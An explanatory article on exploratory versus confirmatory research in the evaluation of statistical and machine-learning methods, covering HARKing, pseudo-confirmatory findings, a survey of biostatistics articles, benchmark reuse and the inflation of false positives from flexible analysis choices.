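# Exploratory and confirmatory research in the evaluation of machine-learning and statistical methods

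## What do exploratory and confirmatory mean in research on methods?

Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, and its design may change as results come in. Confirmatory research tests a precise hypothesis, and researchers fix the hypothesis, design and analysis before they know the results. Psychologists and medical researchers have used these terms for decades. People who study statistical and machine-learning methods have paid much less attention to the distinction, although their studies differ in the same ways.

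Suppose a researcher is studying random forests, a method that makes predictions by combining the votes of many decision trees. She runs it on whatever data she can get, such as hospital records, loan applications and satellite images. She looks at where the predictions go wrong and notices that errors are more common when one outcome is rare. She adds more datasets with rare outcomes to see whether the pattern continues, and drops a measure of accuracy that had made it hard to see. By the end, she has a new suspicion that random forests do worse on such data.

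Now suppose that, before running any experiments, a team writes down a prediction that random forests will misclassify fewer cases than logistic regression (an older method that predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs) on medical datasets with fewer than 1,000 patients and more than 100 measurements per patient. The team lists 60 such datasets, describes how it will tune both methods, and states what average difference would count as a win for random forests. It then runs the comparison, which tests only that prediction.

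Both studies produce a table of error rates, and the tables may look alike. Only the team's table can count as a test, because only the team's prediction could have failed. If the lone researcher wrote up her suspicion as though she had set out to test it, readers could not tell. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, call such a result a pseudo-confirmatory finding.

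### What counts as research on methods

Both imagined studies are empirical methodological research, the study of how data-analysis or learning methods behave, using real or simulated data. Lange and colleagues use "method" broadly to include statistical tests, learning algorithms, plots, indices and formulas for choosing a sample size. The method has to be the object of study. A cardiologist who fits a random forest to predict which patients will have heart attacks is studying heart attacks, so this would not count as methodological research, whereas it would if a statistician fitted the same forest to the same records to learn how forests handle rare outcomes.

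Researchers can also learn about a method through mathematical proof, by deriving how it behaves from assumptions about the data rather than from data. Dietterich (1997) explained in *Fundamental Experimental Research in Machine Learning* that proof is not enough, because an algorithm performs well when its assumptions match the structure of the world, and mathematics cannot show whether they do. Lange and colleagues also leave out the invention of a method, which is the tinkering that happens before it has a definite form. The boundary between invention and evaluation is less clear in practice, since inventors usually publish a new method together with its first evaluation.

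Most empirical research on methods takes one of two forms. In a benchmark study, researchers compare several methods on a set of datasets using stated performance measures. In a simulation study, they evaluate methods on artificial data generated by a process they specify. Because they know the true values in a simulation, they can check, for example, whether a method's 95% confidence intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. They usually can't do this with real data, but artificial data may not resemble the data found in practice. Either form can be a neutral comparison study, in which researchers compare existing methods, have no stake in any of them and know them all about equally well.

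### Where the distinction comes from

The statistician John Tukey gave the distinction its best-known form, though he was not the first to draw it. Hagen (2018), in *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science*, points out that de Groot had separated exploration from confirmation in 1956, and that de Groot already considered the point an old one. Tukey had worked on both sides. According to a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025), his book *Exploratory Data Analysis* appeared in 1977, and he probably began that line of work in the 1960s. That was ten or fifteen years after his influential work on multiple comparisons, the problem that anyone who runs many tests will get some positive results by luck. (The title of the post is an objection to the distinction, and other critics share it.)

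Tukey (1980), in *We need both exploratory and confirmatory*, described exploratory analysis as an attitude, a flexibility and a reliance on graphs, not a bundle of techniques. He thought that finding the question often mattered more than finding the answer, and that confirmatory analysis was easier to teach and to computerize. In passages that Hagen quotes, Tukey held that a truly confirmatory study almost has to have a single main question, which must determine the design, data collection, monitoring and analysis. It takes a lot of exploration to arrive at a question that precise. Hagen compares the ideal confirmatory study to turning a crank. The comparison is nearly literal in research on methods, where the whole study can be a program written in advance.

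An early use of the term in machine learning had a different meaning. Dietterich (1990), in *Exploratory Research in Machine Learning*, an editorial for the journal *Machine Learning*, defined exploratory research as the search for new tasks that existing methods cannot solve. He placed it at the start of a sequence of six phases:

1. exploring a problem until the task has a precise definition;
2. developing methods for it;
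3. evaluating a method, typically on its own;
4. comparing methods under controlled conditions;
5. analysing the task and the methods mathematically;
6. building a theory that ties the results together.

According to Dietterich, a good exploratory paper states a new learning problem precisely and shows that it is more than superficially new. It also discusses whether the problem can be solved, identifies the important issues, and sets an agenda for other researchers. He cited three papers as models, none of which contained the kind of empirical verification required in later phases. He welcomed careful experiments and theorems but worried that they would crowd out this looser work and leave the field to "algorithm polishing".

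In Dietterich's scheme, a comparison of two classifiers belongs to phase four and is not exploratory. For Lange and colleagues, the same comparison is exploratory if the researchers ran it without a specific hypothesis. In 1990, "exploratory" meant that a researcher was studying a new task, but it now describes whether the researcher started with a specific hypothesis.

In psychology, the distinction became pressing when researchers repeated published experiments and many of the findings failed to replicate. Replication here means reaching the same scientific conclusion in a new study. This is a stronger result than computational reproducibility, which only requires that rerunning the original code on the original data gives the same numbers. Lange and colleagues report that observers of this crisis listed a lack of awareness of the exploratory and confirmatory modes of research as one of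 its causes.

Medicine has built the distinction into its institutions more than any other field. The FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the American edition of a guideline written for drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, defines a confirmatory trial as an adequately controlled trial that tests hypotheses stated in advance. Researchers may change an exploratory trial as results accumulate and may choose hypotheses after looking at the data, so a drug company cannot base its formal proof of efficacy on such trials.

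Researchers have since applied the distinction to research done before human trials. Kimmelman, Mogil and Dirnagl (2014), in *Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation*, observed that most animal studies are sets of small, flexible experiments. They proposed a separate class of rigid studies, resembling clinical trials, for any drug about to enter human testing. More recently, *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* presented confirmatory animal studies as a decisive check before clinical trials begin.

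### What separates the two modes

Lange and colleagues applied these definitions to research on methods. A confirmatory study needs a testable, justified hypothesis formed before the study begins. Exploratory researchers may have hunches, even strong ones, but these can be loose and can change during the study. It is a problem when a paper presents a hunch that arose from the results as a prediction, a practice called HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). HARKing is not necessarily dishonest, since people easily come to believe in hindsight that they expected what they found.

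An exploratory study may use any data, but a confirmatory study needs data other than those that suggested the hypothesis, which often means collecting new data. A confirmatory benchmark therefore cannot reuse the datasets on which the pattern was first noticed. In a simulation, a researcher can easily generate a million new datasets. But if they come from the same artificial process that suggested the hypothesis, they can show only that the pattern was not an accident of the random numbers, and not whether it holds under other processes.

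The modes also differ in how much freedom researchers keep. Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices of data, measure, comparison and analysis that a study leaves open and that can affect its result. Exploratory researchers use this freedom to raise the chance of seeing something unexpected. Confirmatory researchers give up as much of it as they can. One credible way to do so is preregistration, which means filing a time-stamped study plan in a public registry before collecting or analysing the data, so that outsiders can compare the plan with the paper. Such a plan can cover many choices. Researchers who use the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) name the main outcome, statistical test and decision rule for each confirmatory analysis. They also disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried beforehand and which models they tested during development.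 If a language model grades the answers, they commit to its version and instructions.

Finally, exploratory researchers tolerate some false alarms to avoid missing a good idea (high sensitivity, in statistical terms), while confirmatory researchers tolerate missing some good ideas to avoid accepting a bad one (high specificity). Kimmelman and colleagues explain the reason for this difference in preclinical research, and it holds wherever good ideas are rare.

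Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate improvements to a method really work. An exploratory study that detects 90% of the real improvements and wrongly passes 5% of the rest will flag 9 real improvements and about 50 useless ones. Roughly five out of six promising findings are then false, even though the study was done properly. If those 59 candidates go through a stricter test on new data, one that still detects 90% of the real improvements but passes only 1% of the useless ones, about 8 real improvements and an average of 0.5 useless ones will pass. The second stage works only because its errors are independent of the first stage's. On the old data, the same flukes would tend to pass again.

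Lange and colleagues summarise the contrast in a table adapted from one Dirnagl made for animal studies. They call their version tentative. More plus signs mean that a feature matters more in that mode.

| Feature | Exploratory | Confirmatory |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and adapting methods | +++ | + |
| Precise hypotheses and strong evidence | + | +++ |
| Detailed protocol before the start | + | +++ |
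| Reasons for the number of real datasets | + | +++ |
| Statistical tests or other justification | + | +++ |
| Preregistration | + | +++ |
| Transparent, detailed reporting | +++ | +++ |
| Computational reproducibility | +++ | +++ |
| Neutrality towards the methods | + | +++ |
| Internal validity (control of biases) | ++ | +++ |
| External validity (generality) | – | ++ |
| Sensitivity (finding what might work) | +++ | + |
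| Specificity (weeding out false positives) | + | +++ |

Openness about what the researchers did is equally important in both columns, so an exploratory study should be reported as carefully as a confirmatory one. In the row on generality, even confirmatory research gets only two plus signs. A benchmark may show convincingly that one method beat another on 60 datasets without making clear which other datasets the result applies to.

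### Hypotheses that a study of methods can test

The most natural hypothesis for someone with a new method is "our method is better". Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) list this hypothesis as a pitfall in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, which gives guidelines for research on selecting and configuring algorithms. "Better" can mean too many things, and often no result would count against the hypothesis. They want researchers to specify where, how and why a method works.

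Lange and colleagues offer seven generic hypotheses that could serve instead. For every one of them the researcher has to name the setting (which kind of real datasets, which range of simulated conditions or which benchmark collection) and define each term in the claim. What this involves varies a good deal:

- *Statistical test A does not hold its nominal type I error if condition C fails.* The type I error rate is how often a test reports an effect where none exists, and the nominal rate is the one the user asked for, commonly 5%. The researcher must state how badly C fails and what excess over 5% matters. With 10,000 simulated datasets, the observed rate has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. She could easily tell a true rate of 6% from 5%, but not one of 5.1%.
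- *Regression approach A needs a sample larger than N to converge*, that is, for its fitting routine to settle on an answer. This depends on the software's stopping rule and on the number of variables, and somebody has to decide how many failed runs count as a failure to converge.
- *A and B yield similar results*, or *A and B have similar performances*. These are separate claims, since two methods can make equally many mistakes about different patients. Both need a margin within which a difference is too small to care about. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small enough study will fail to find almost anything.
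- *A is more robust than B in setting X, and B more robust than A in setting Y.* Robust against what? Outliers, missing values and wrong labels are different threats. The borders of X and Y also need drawing before the results suggest where to draw them.
- *A always performs better than or similarly to B.* One clear counterexample refutes this and no number of successes proves it, so "always" has to refer to some bounded class of data.
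- *A is on average X times faster than B.* The answer can change with the hardware, the implementation and the size of the data. It can even change with the kind of average, since the mean of the speed ratios and the ratio of the total running times need not agree.

For studies on real data, the plan should also justify the number of datasets. When the question is how two methods compare across datasets in general, the sample size is the number of datasets, so a comparison on three datasets with a million rows each has a sample size of three.

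### Two kinds of exploration

In *Position*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) divide exploratory work on methods into two kinds according to its purpose. Insight-oriented exploratory research aims to understand a problem, an existing method or a phenomenon, and the researchers have no method of their own to promote. One of their examples is the 2021 paper on "grokking" by Power and colleagues, who trained neural networks on small artificial tasks, such as arithmetic with a limited set of numbers. Some networks began to answer unseen cases correctly long after they had fitted the training examples perfectly. The paper didn't propose a better method, but it reported a phenomenon for other researchers to explain.

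Method-developing exploratory research is the experimentation involved in building a new method, such as trying variants, adjusting settings and settling implementation details. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026), a paper on a signal-analysis method, provides an example. Two of its studies, one on heart recordings and one on machine bearings, failed criteria that the researchers had declared in advance. They then used the same data to develop the method further. That was a sensible use of a failure, but the data can no longer be used to test the method because they helped shape it.

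Herrmann and colleagues think machine learning has too little insight-oriented work, partly because reviewers tend to ask for an improved application or a theorem. They see nothing in principle that prevents researchers from doing more of it. Their complaint about method-developing work is that researchers usually report it in the same paper as the finished method, as if it were a test the method had passed.

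### What the labels do not mean

A study can use significance tests without being confirmatory, although the tests add a good deal to that impression. A significance test estimates how surprising the data would be if, for instance, two methods performed equally well. The calculation assumes that the researcher would have made the same comparison whatever the data looked like. This assumption no longer holds after weeks of trying variants and keeping the best one, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude that this phase largely invalidates the tests that follow it. In *Could a phase model help to improve translational animal research?*, the medical statisticians Mayer, Tuckermann and Muche (2022) similarly warn against reading p-values from animal experiments as confirmatory unless the study meets crucial methodological requirements.

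Lange and colleagues require a confirmatory study to have some form of inference, or at least a clear criterion, which need not be a significance test. For example, the criterion could be "lower error on at least 45 of the 60 datasets", provided that the researchers wrote down the 45 beforehand.

Exploratory research also needs a clear aim, and it is not inferior to confirmatory research. The FDA expects clear and precise objectives in exploratory trials, as in all others. Eimer and colleagues expect an exploratory project to start from a goal with a basis in earlier work. Their example is a study of how well Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding good settings in few attempts, works in a new application, and which quality measures hold up when the data contain outliers. The study has definite questions but no predicted answers. Their confirmatory example tests a prediction that stopping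 the search for an algorithm's settings early will perform about as well as a full search on benchmarks where early stopping has worked before, though worse in some domains.

Kimmelman and colleagues argue that confirmatory standards, such as large samples and conservative statistics, may be counterproductive in exploratory research because they use up resources that could have gone into trying more ideas. This seems right for research on methods too, at least where each experiment takes a lot of resources. Where a simulation takes only a few minutes of computing, the argument for small samples is much weaker.

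A single paper can contain both exploratory and confirmatory analyses, so the labels apply to each analysis rather than to the whole paper. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition*, which is unusually explicit about this, calls only three of its analyses confirmatory. For each of these, the outcome, the rival methods and the correction for multiple tests were fixed before the test data were evaluated, and the paper draws a claim from the result. It classes everything else as exploratory or descriptive, including two studies that failed their declared criteria. That last choice is debatable, because a prediction that fails a criterion declared in advance has still been tested, and only the later use of the data was exploratory. The paper discloses both failures, but a reader who looked only at the analyses labelled confirmatory would not learn of them.

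## How much published research on methods looks confirmatory but is not?

Few researchers who study methods label their analyses as exploratory or confirmatory, so readers usually have to infer the status of a result from its presentation. Lange and colleagues introduced the term "pseudo-confirmatory" for a finding that researchers present as confirmatory although it did not come from confirmatory research. Exploratory research is not a problem if researchers describe it as exploratory. Pseudo-confirmatory findings are hard to count because someone has to establish both how the researchers reached a result and how much certainty they conveyed.

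### How exploration comes to look like a test

The best-known way that exploratory research comes to look confirmatory is HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. For example, a researcher might try a new classifier on 20 datasets and find that it does no better than its rivals overall but wins on the five datasets with the most missing values. She then writes in her introduction that she built the classifier to handle missing values, and reports only those five datasets as its evaluation. Every number in her paper is correct, but readers cannot tell from it that she chose the hypothesis and the datasets after seeing the results.

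*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version of this under the name "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. Several graduate students start from an existing network and change its design or settings by trial and error. When a change brings a small gain, they continue in that direction until they have something publishable, and then somebody finds an explanation for why it works. Gencoglu and colleagues consider the whole process to be driven by HARKing. That seems too broad, because trial and error is a normal way to build a method, and the HARKing starts when researchers present the explanation as the idea that led them to the design.

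Researchers often propose a method without stating a hypothesis. They show a table in which the method performs best and leave readers to treat the table as a test of the claim that it is better. If they used the same datasets while developing the method, they have in effect fitted the claim to the results. Lange and colleagues regard this as a particularly subtle form of HARKing that is hard to detect.

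Researchers can also start with a confirmatory test and undermine it through choices they make along the way. Suppose a team plans to compare five methods on 30 datasets. One rival method crashes on six of them, and the team drops those six after seeing that its favoured method did badly there. Lange and colleagues list such late exclusions of datasets or methods among the questionable practices in benchmark studies, along with running many versions of a benchmark in the hope that one will put a particular method ahead. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) add late decisions about preparing the data in *The worst of both worlds*, which compares research errors in psychology and machine learning. In machine translation, for instance, researchers can raise accuracy by filtering certain translation artefacts out of the dataset.

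Any one of these decisions may be defensible. A method that crashes has no error rate, for example, so the team has to decide how to handle the crash. The problem is that the team decided after it knew which method would benefit. Lange and colleagues think that most researchers who do this mean no harm, but that anyone running a confirmatory study could and should avoid it.

A third kind of pseudo-confirmatory finding arises when researchers run an exploratory simulation and describe it honestly, but end with firm advice about which method people should use. Siepe and colleagues, whom Lange and colleagues quote, reject the argument that simulation studies need less rigour because they are exploratory, since many have "the explicit goal of deriving recommendations for the use of methods". Gencoglu and colleagues describe similar overreach with real data. Researchers have extensively used the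 dataset *Labeled Faces in the Wild* to test whether systems can recognise faces in unconstrained conditions, although it contains only photographs of famous people.

Lange and colleagues call such studies pseudo-confirmatory "in a slightly different sense". Readers can spot this problem by comparing a study's conclusions with its design, but they can't detect HARKing or a quietly altered plan that way. Tentative advice from an exploratory study is still better than none for someone who has to choose a method by next week. Whether the advice is too firm depends on its wording, and two careful readers could disagree.

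### A survey of 115 articles

Lange and colleagues surveyed two biostatistics journals, the *Biometrical Journal* and *Statistics in Medicine*. They started with the latest issues available in 2023 and worked backwards, skipping special issues, until they had at least 50 articles with empirical research on methods from each journal. This gave them 122 research articles, 115 of which contained such research. The first author read them all and consulted the last author when uncertain. To limit subjective judgement, they recorded fairly objective features, such as whether an article stated a hypothesis, rather than classifying each article as exploratory or confirmatory.

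| Feature | Articles (of 115) |
|---|---|
| Calls any part of its research exploratory or confirmatory | 0 |
| States hypotheses or predictions explicitly | 1 |
| Evaluates at least one method or variant proposed in the same article | 106 |
| Evaluates existing methods only | 9 |
| Studies methods on simulated data only | 100 |
| Studies methods on real data only | 11 |
| Studies methods on both | 4 |

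Chipman and colleagues wrote the one article with explicit hypotheses, which studied a procedure for assigning people to the arms of a trial by matching them with similar participants as they enrol. They predicted that the best threshold for a match would depend on the sample size and on two features of the participants' characteristics, and that each of several extensions to the procedure would improve the balance between the groups and the efficiency of the estimates.

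Lange and colleagues still do not regard this study as confirmatory. Chipman and colleagues had proposed some of the procedures themselves, called their simulated scenarios "simplified settings" without discussing how realistic they were, and did not explain where the hypotheses came from. The prediction about the threshold also gave no size for the effect, so almost any variation in the best threshold would have agreed with it.

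In many other articles the authors reported that their results were "as expected", and a few described their expectations before presenting the study. Lange and colleagues conclude that researchers on methods do have hypotheses in advance but generally don't report them. This is probably true of many researchers, but people also write "as expected" when a result seems obvious in hindsight, and nobody can tell the two cases apart without a dated record of the prediction.

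The survey provides good evidence that confirmatory research was rare in these two journals. By the usual definition, a confirmatory study needs a hypothesis stated in advance, and 114 of the 115 articles did not state one. The exception presented new methods, so none of the nine articles about existing methods stated a hypothesis. Some of the 114 teams may have made a precise prediction without publishing it, but readers could not have checked the results against it. Researchers in preclinical medicine have proposed treating all research as exploratory unless its authors explicitly state that it is confirmatory, and Lange and colleagues endorse this rule. Under it, all 115 articles are exploratory.

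It is less clear how many of the articles contain pseudo-confirmatory findings. The survey did not assess how firmly authors worded their conclusions, and it could not detect changed plans or hypotheses written after the results. The missing labels don't show that anyone passed off exploratory work as confirmatory, since labeling was not customary. Lange and colleagues say they cannot be certain how common either mode of research is, but they "suspect" that pseudo-confirmatory findings are fairly common. Their data support this statement better than the claim in their discussion that the survey "demonstrated" that research on methods is pseudo-confirmatory in many instances.

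The 92% share of articles that evaluated a new method is also not representative of research on methods as a whole, because both journals emphasise new methodology in their scope descriptions and the survey skipped special issues, one place where journals collect comparisons of existing methods. Still, new methods seem to dominate beyond these two journals. Lange and colleagues cite two similar surveys, limited to studies on real data, in which the share was 83% and 78%.

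### Would a stated hypothesis have been enough?

Lange and colleagues argue that, with few exceptions, the first evaluation of a new method is exploratory, because its developers have too little evidence to plan a test, have a stake in the outcome, and have often used the same data to build the method. They therefore think that adding hypotheses to the study plan would rarely make an evaluation confirmatory when the same paper proposes the method.

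The lack of earlier evidence is the weakest of these reasons. To plan a test, researchers need to know roughly how large an advantage to expect, in which settings, and how much it varies between datasets, since this determines how many datasets they need. Nobody has published this information about a new method, but its inventors have usually run many experiments that they did not report. If the method is a small variation on an old one, they can also draw on what is known about the old one. So they may know enough to plan a test, but they can no longer run it on the datasets they learned this from.

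One solution is to build the method on some data, freeze it, write the plan, and evaluate the method on other data. Lange and colleagues describe the lack of evidence as a "likely practical limitation", which does not rule out a confirmatory test in principle.

The authors' stake in their method is a more serious problem, but it does not by itself prevent a study from being confirmatory. Drug companies run confirmatory trials of their own products, and regulators accept the results because the companies commit to a plan, assign patients at random and, where possible, keep doctors and patients from knowing who received which treatment. Researchers on methods could adopt similar safeguards, such as having an analyst compare the results without knowing which method produced them.

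Unlike the comparison drug in a clinical trial, which usually arrives as a finished product, a rival algorithm has to be installed, tuned and sometimes programmed from scratch, and inventors know their own method much better than its competitors. Boulesteix and Eugster (2018), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, report that researchers tend to accept slightly poor results caused by a problem in a competing method's code, but search obstinately for the error when the method is their own. They may also choose poor settings for a rival without realising it, pick a variant that experts know to be inferior, or leave out the best rivals. Hiding the names of the methods during the analysis would not fix any of these problems.

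These differences in implementation quality can be large. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers that had examined evaluation practice in various parts of machine learning. One of those papers compared three implementations of TRPO, an algorithm for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). On a simulated running task, the best implementation earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, and the next best earned 500. Researchers who happened to use the second-best version as their baseline could have reported a fourfold improvement without improving the algorithm.

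Leakage, the reuse of development data in the evaluation, is the hardest of the three problems for an outsider to assess. Lange and colleagues describe a direct and an indirect form. In the direct form, inventors evaluate a method on datasets that guided its design, so it fits the peculiarities of those datasets and performs better on them than it will elsewhere. In the indirect form, they have never run the method on a dataset, but they design it using what they know about the dataset's characteristics or about which methods have done well on it.

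The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Machine-learning researchers normally set aside part of each dataset as a test set, but on popular benchmarks thousands of people have used the same test sets for years. Gencoglu and colleagues argue that most research in effect uses the test set to choose between models. They cite an experiment by Recht and colleagues, who built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small images, and found that the accuracy of several networks dropped by 4–15%.

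Liao and colleagues drew on a wider set of experiments and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that as much as a decade of reuse had caused little or no overfitting to the test sets of CIFAR-10, the much larger image collection ImageNet, other well-known benchmarks and more than 100 classification contests on the competition website Kaggle. A drop in accuracy does not necessarily contradict this. Gencoglu and colleagues mention that the new ImageNet test images seem to have been slightly harder than the old ones. Harder images lower every method's score and need not favour the methods that researchers had tuned on the old test set.

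This result weakens the leakage argument for large classification benchmarks, but it may not extend to all research on methods, for two reasons. First, luck affects scores more when the test set is small. On 50,000 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, so luck can add little to a method's score. On the records of 100 patients, the standard error is 4 points, and inventors who try many variants have a good chance of finding one that looks better than it is. Second, Liao and colleagues caution that the experiments mostly concern classification, and that benchmarks for predicting quantities may suffer more.

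The other reason is that a method can do equally well on new images from the same source and still fit that source too closely. In one study that Liao and colleagues describe, networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were not likely to classify chest X-rays better. Testing on fresh examples from a familiar benchmark can't reveal this. Simulations, which made up most of the survey by Lange and colleagues, have the same limitation, since a researcher may have chosen the artificial process with her own method in mind.

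Lange and colleagues allow that an article introducing a new method can make confirmatory claims about something else, such as how two existing methods compare. This seems reasonable, because the article's authors have no favourite between those two. Boulesteix and Eugster were wary of extracting neutral comparisons from such articles by ignoring the new method. Authors spend most of their energy on their own method, so they may give the older ones too little attention and underestimate how well they perform. To make a confirmatory claim about existing methods, authors would still need a hypothesis about them and would have to take as much care over them as over their own.

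The three reasons describe well how researchers usually publish new methods, but they do not show that inventors can never test their own methods. An inventor could answer most of the objections by freezing the method, choosing datasets that nobody on the team had worked with, and letting experts run the competing methods. But that is a lot of work, and journals will accept the paper without it.

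### Few datasets, often the same ones

Leakage can also happen between studies. If one team notices a pattern in a well-known dataset and another team tests it on the same dataset, the second team may mistakenly believe that its test is independent. The fewer datasets a field uses, the more often this will happen.

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) examined articles on classification in seven computational journals. Two of the three also wrote a shorter letter with the same title. Macià and colleagues reviewed machine-learning papers in a similar way. Liao and colleagues drew a random sample of 140 papers from four large conferences and kept the 103 that evaluated something on a benchmark. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traced which datasets machine-learning researchers used over time.

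| Survey | Papers | Published | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macià and colleagues | 215 | 2008–2010 | 25.5% used one dataset and 55.5% used 2–10; 63.9% took data from the UCI repository |
| Boulesteix and colleagues | 55 | 2010–2012 | Median of 5 datasets, maximum of 21 |
| Liao and colleagues | 103 | 2016–2021 | Mean of 4.1 datasets; more than 65% used three or fewer |
| Koch and colleagues | 26,691 | 2015–2020 | Growing concentration on fewer datasets within research communities |

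The UCI repository is a public collection of datasets that researchers have used for decades. Macià and colleagues found that 15 datasets each appeared in at least ten of their 215 papers, and that five of these appeared in at least 20, about one paper in eleven. Koch and colleagues found that researchers also borrowed many datasets from other tasks, and that the field as a whole was concentrating on datasets from a few elite institutions.

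*Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) gives more recent figures from a neighbouring field, the analysis of data about students and their learning. It counts 286 uses of 172 open datasets in 204 papers, or about 1.4 datasets per paper. Two-thirds of the datasets (116) had been published before. But each dataset was used less than twice on average, so reuse was much less concentrated than in the machine-learning surveys. The comparison is loose because many learning-analytics papers study students rather than methods.

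These counts do not measure how many findings are pseudo-confirmatory. A study on three datasets can be a good test of a claim about those datasets, or about the kind of data they clearly represent, but it is a poor test of a claim about classification in general. Claims for new methods tend to be general. Liao and colleagues decline to name a correct number of datasets because it depends on the task. Their sample ends in 2021, before most evaluations of today's language models, so the averages may have changed.

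Lange and colleagues also point to how researchers analyse simulations, citing *A Survey of Reporting Practices of Computer Simulation Studies in Statistical Research* (Harwell, Kohli and Peralta-Torres, 2018). The survey examined whether statisticians followed old advice to treat simulation studies as sampling experiments, with a proper design and analysis. It covered 677 articles published in six statistical journals between 1985 and 2012. According to Lange and colleagues, researchers used only graphs and tables to analyse their results in all but one of the articles (99.9%).

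Strikingly, statisticians rarely apply statistical inference to their own experiments, but this is weaker evidence than the missing hypotheses. If a researcher has simulated 10,000 datasets, the random error is often so small that a table is enough to show which method did better in that scenario. She can't tell from the table whether the conclusion holds in other scenarios.

### Why authors present exploration as a test

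Most researchers do not set out to mislead anyone, but journals and conferences reward results that look like a successful test, which partly explains why exploratory work is presented as confirmatory. Hullman and colleagues compare machine learning with psychology, where researchers have often searched, without quite admitting it to themselves, for an analysis that gives a statistically significant result. In machine learning, the equivalent goal is to beat the state of the art (the best published score on a benchmark). Researchers can do this by improving the method, but also by exploiting flexibility in how they set up the comparison. Gencoglu and colleagues call the latter "SotA-hacking", which typically includes training the new method on additional data, combining several models into one, or comparing it with poorly implemented rivals.

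Negative results are hard to publish. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams that independently have the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight teams get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a significant improvement by chance, and the tenth adjusts the method until it seems to be an improvement. Readers see two independent papers that agree. The ninth team may have done everything right, including writing down its hypothesis in advance, but its result is still misleading because the other eight results are unpublished. Boulesteix and Eugster admit that the story is a caricature, and that real examples are difficult to give because such failures stay unpublished.

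They also admit that publishing every failure would be no solution, because most researchers have more bad ideas than good ones and nobody wants to read about all of them. They suggest reporting disappointing methods within large comparison studies, but they found that many journals gave such studies little consideration and preferred new methods. They ask whether anyone could imagine medical journals publishing only small, early trials of new treatments and never the large trials that follow.

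Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, argue that the leading general machine-learning conferences have no real place for experiments that neither improve an application nor prove a theorem. In the most recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR at the time, they found no subject area for such work, no mention of it in the calls for papers and no guidelines for reviewing it. Reviewers therefore judged it by the standards for new technology or for theory. A researcher who finds something interesting about how an existing method behaves can probably publish it most easily by turning it into a new method and adding a table in which that method performs best.

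Researchers would gain little by adding a hypothesis. Gencoglu and colleagues point out that nobody in machine learning expects researchers to form hypotheses before experimenting, which also makes it easier to leave out unfavorable results. By not stating a precise prediction, a researcher avoids the risk of being wrong in public and can present whatever worked. Competition adds to the pressure. Submissions to NeurIPS doubled between 2016 and 2018, and the share of papers about deep neural networks at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, rose from 1% in 2013 to 25% in 2017.

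Reviewers who expect a new method to beat all others in every respect are being unrealistic, and they encourage authors to pick their best results from many combinations of datasets, settings and performance measures. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* places much of the responsibility for this on reviewers and journal editors. If editors accepted methods that do better in some situations and worse in others, authors would be freer to report both kinds of result.

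This account of the incentives is plausible, and people in several fields have reached it independently, but the evidence for it is mostly their own experience. Nakkiran and Belkin call the problem "folklore" before listing their observations. Gencoglu and colleagues describe their paper as a discussion by insiders, and their evidence that journals disfavour negative results comes largely from clinical research. None of them measured how often machine-learning papers went unpublished because their results were negative, or how often researchers recast an exploratory study to get it published.

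Some venues have started to change what they accept. The *Biometrical Journal* published a special collection on neutral comparison studies in 2024. Herrmann and colleagues list several newer machine-learning outlets that welcome work such as reproducibility studies or analyses of existing systems, including the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and a NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks that began in 2021. They doubt that these outlets will be enough while researchers still regard such work as second-class. As a sign of that attitude, they quote the stated purpose of *Transactions*, which includes making room for topics that "may not yet be accepted in mainstream venues".

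## Why do vague hypotheses and choices made after seeing results mislead?

A vague hypothesis gives a study many ways to succeed. If the researcher chooses among them after seeing the results, she will tend to choose one that turned out well partly by luck. A small example shows how large the effect can be.

### One claim, twelve tests

Suppose a researcher has run methods A and B on 60 datasets and wants to know whether A performs better, but has not decided what "performs better" means. She could measure accuracy (the share of cases a method classifies correctly) or balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class, which gives rare classes more weight). She could use all 60 datasets, only those without missing values, or only the small ones. She could summarise the differences between A and B by their mean or their median. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 specific hypotheses, and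 she could defend any of them to a reviewer.

If A comes out ahead in any of the 12, she can report that A performs better. So she has tested whether at least one of 12 statements looks true, although her paper will present a test of only one.

Now suppose that A and B are equally good in all 12 respects, and that she tests each hypothesis at the one-sided 5% level. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them favours A is

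1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

She thinks that her risk of a false alarm is 5%, but it is 46%.

In practice the tests would not be independent, because they use the same runs on overlapping datasets. A dataset on which A scored well by chance will raise A's score in most of the 12 comparisons. If every pair of comparisons has a correlation of 0.75, the risk falls to about 18%. It would fall to 5% only if all 12 tests always agreed, because her choice of test would then make no difference.

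She could fix the problem by choosing one version before seeing the results. She could also test all 12 at a stricter level of 5%/12, or about 0.4%, which keeps the total risk of a false positive at or below 5% however correlated the tests are. But to set that level, she has to know how many versions she would have been willing to report.

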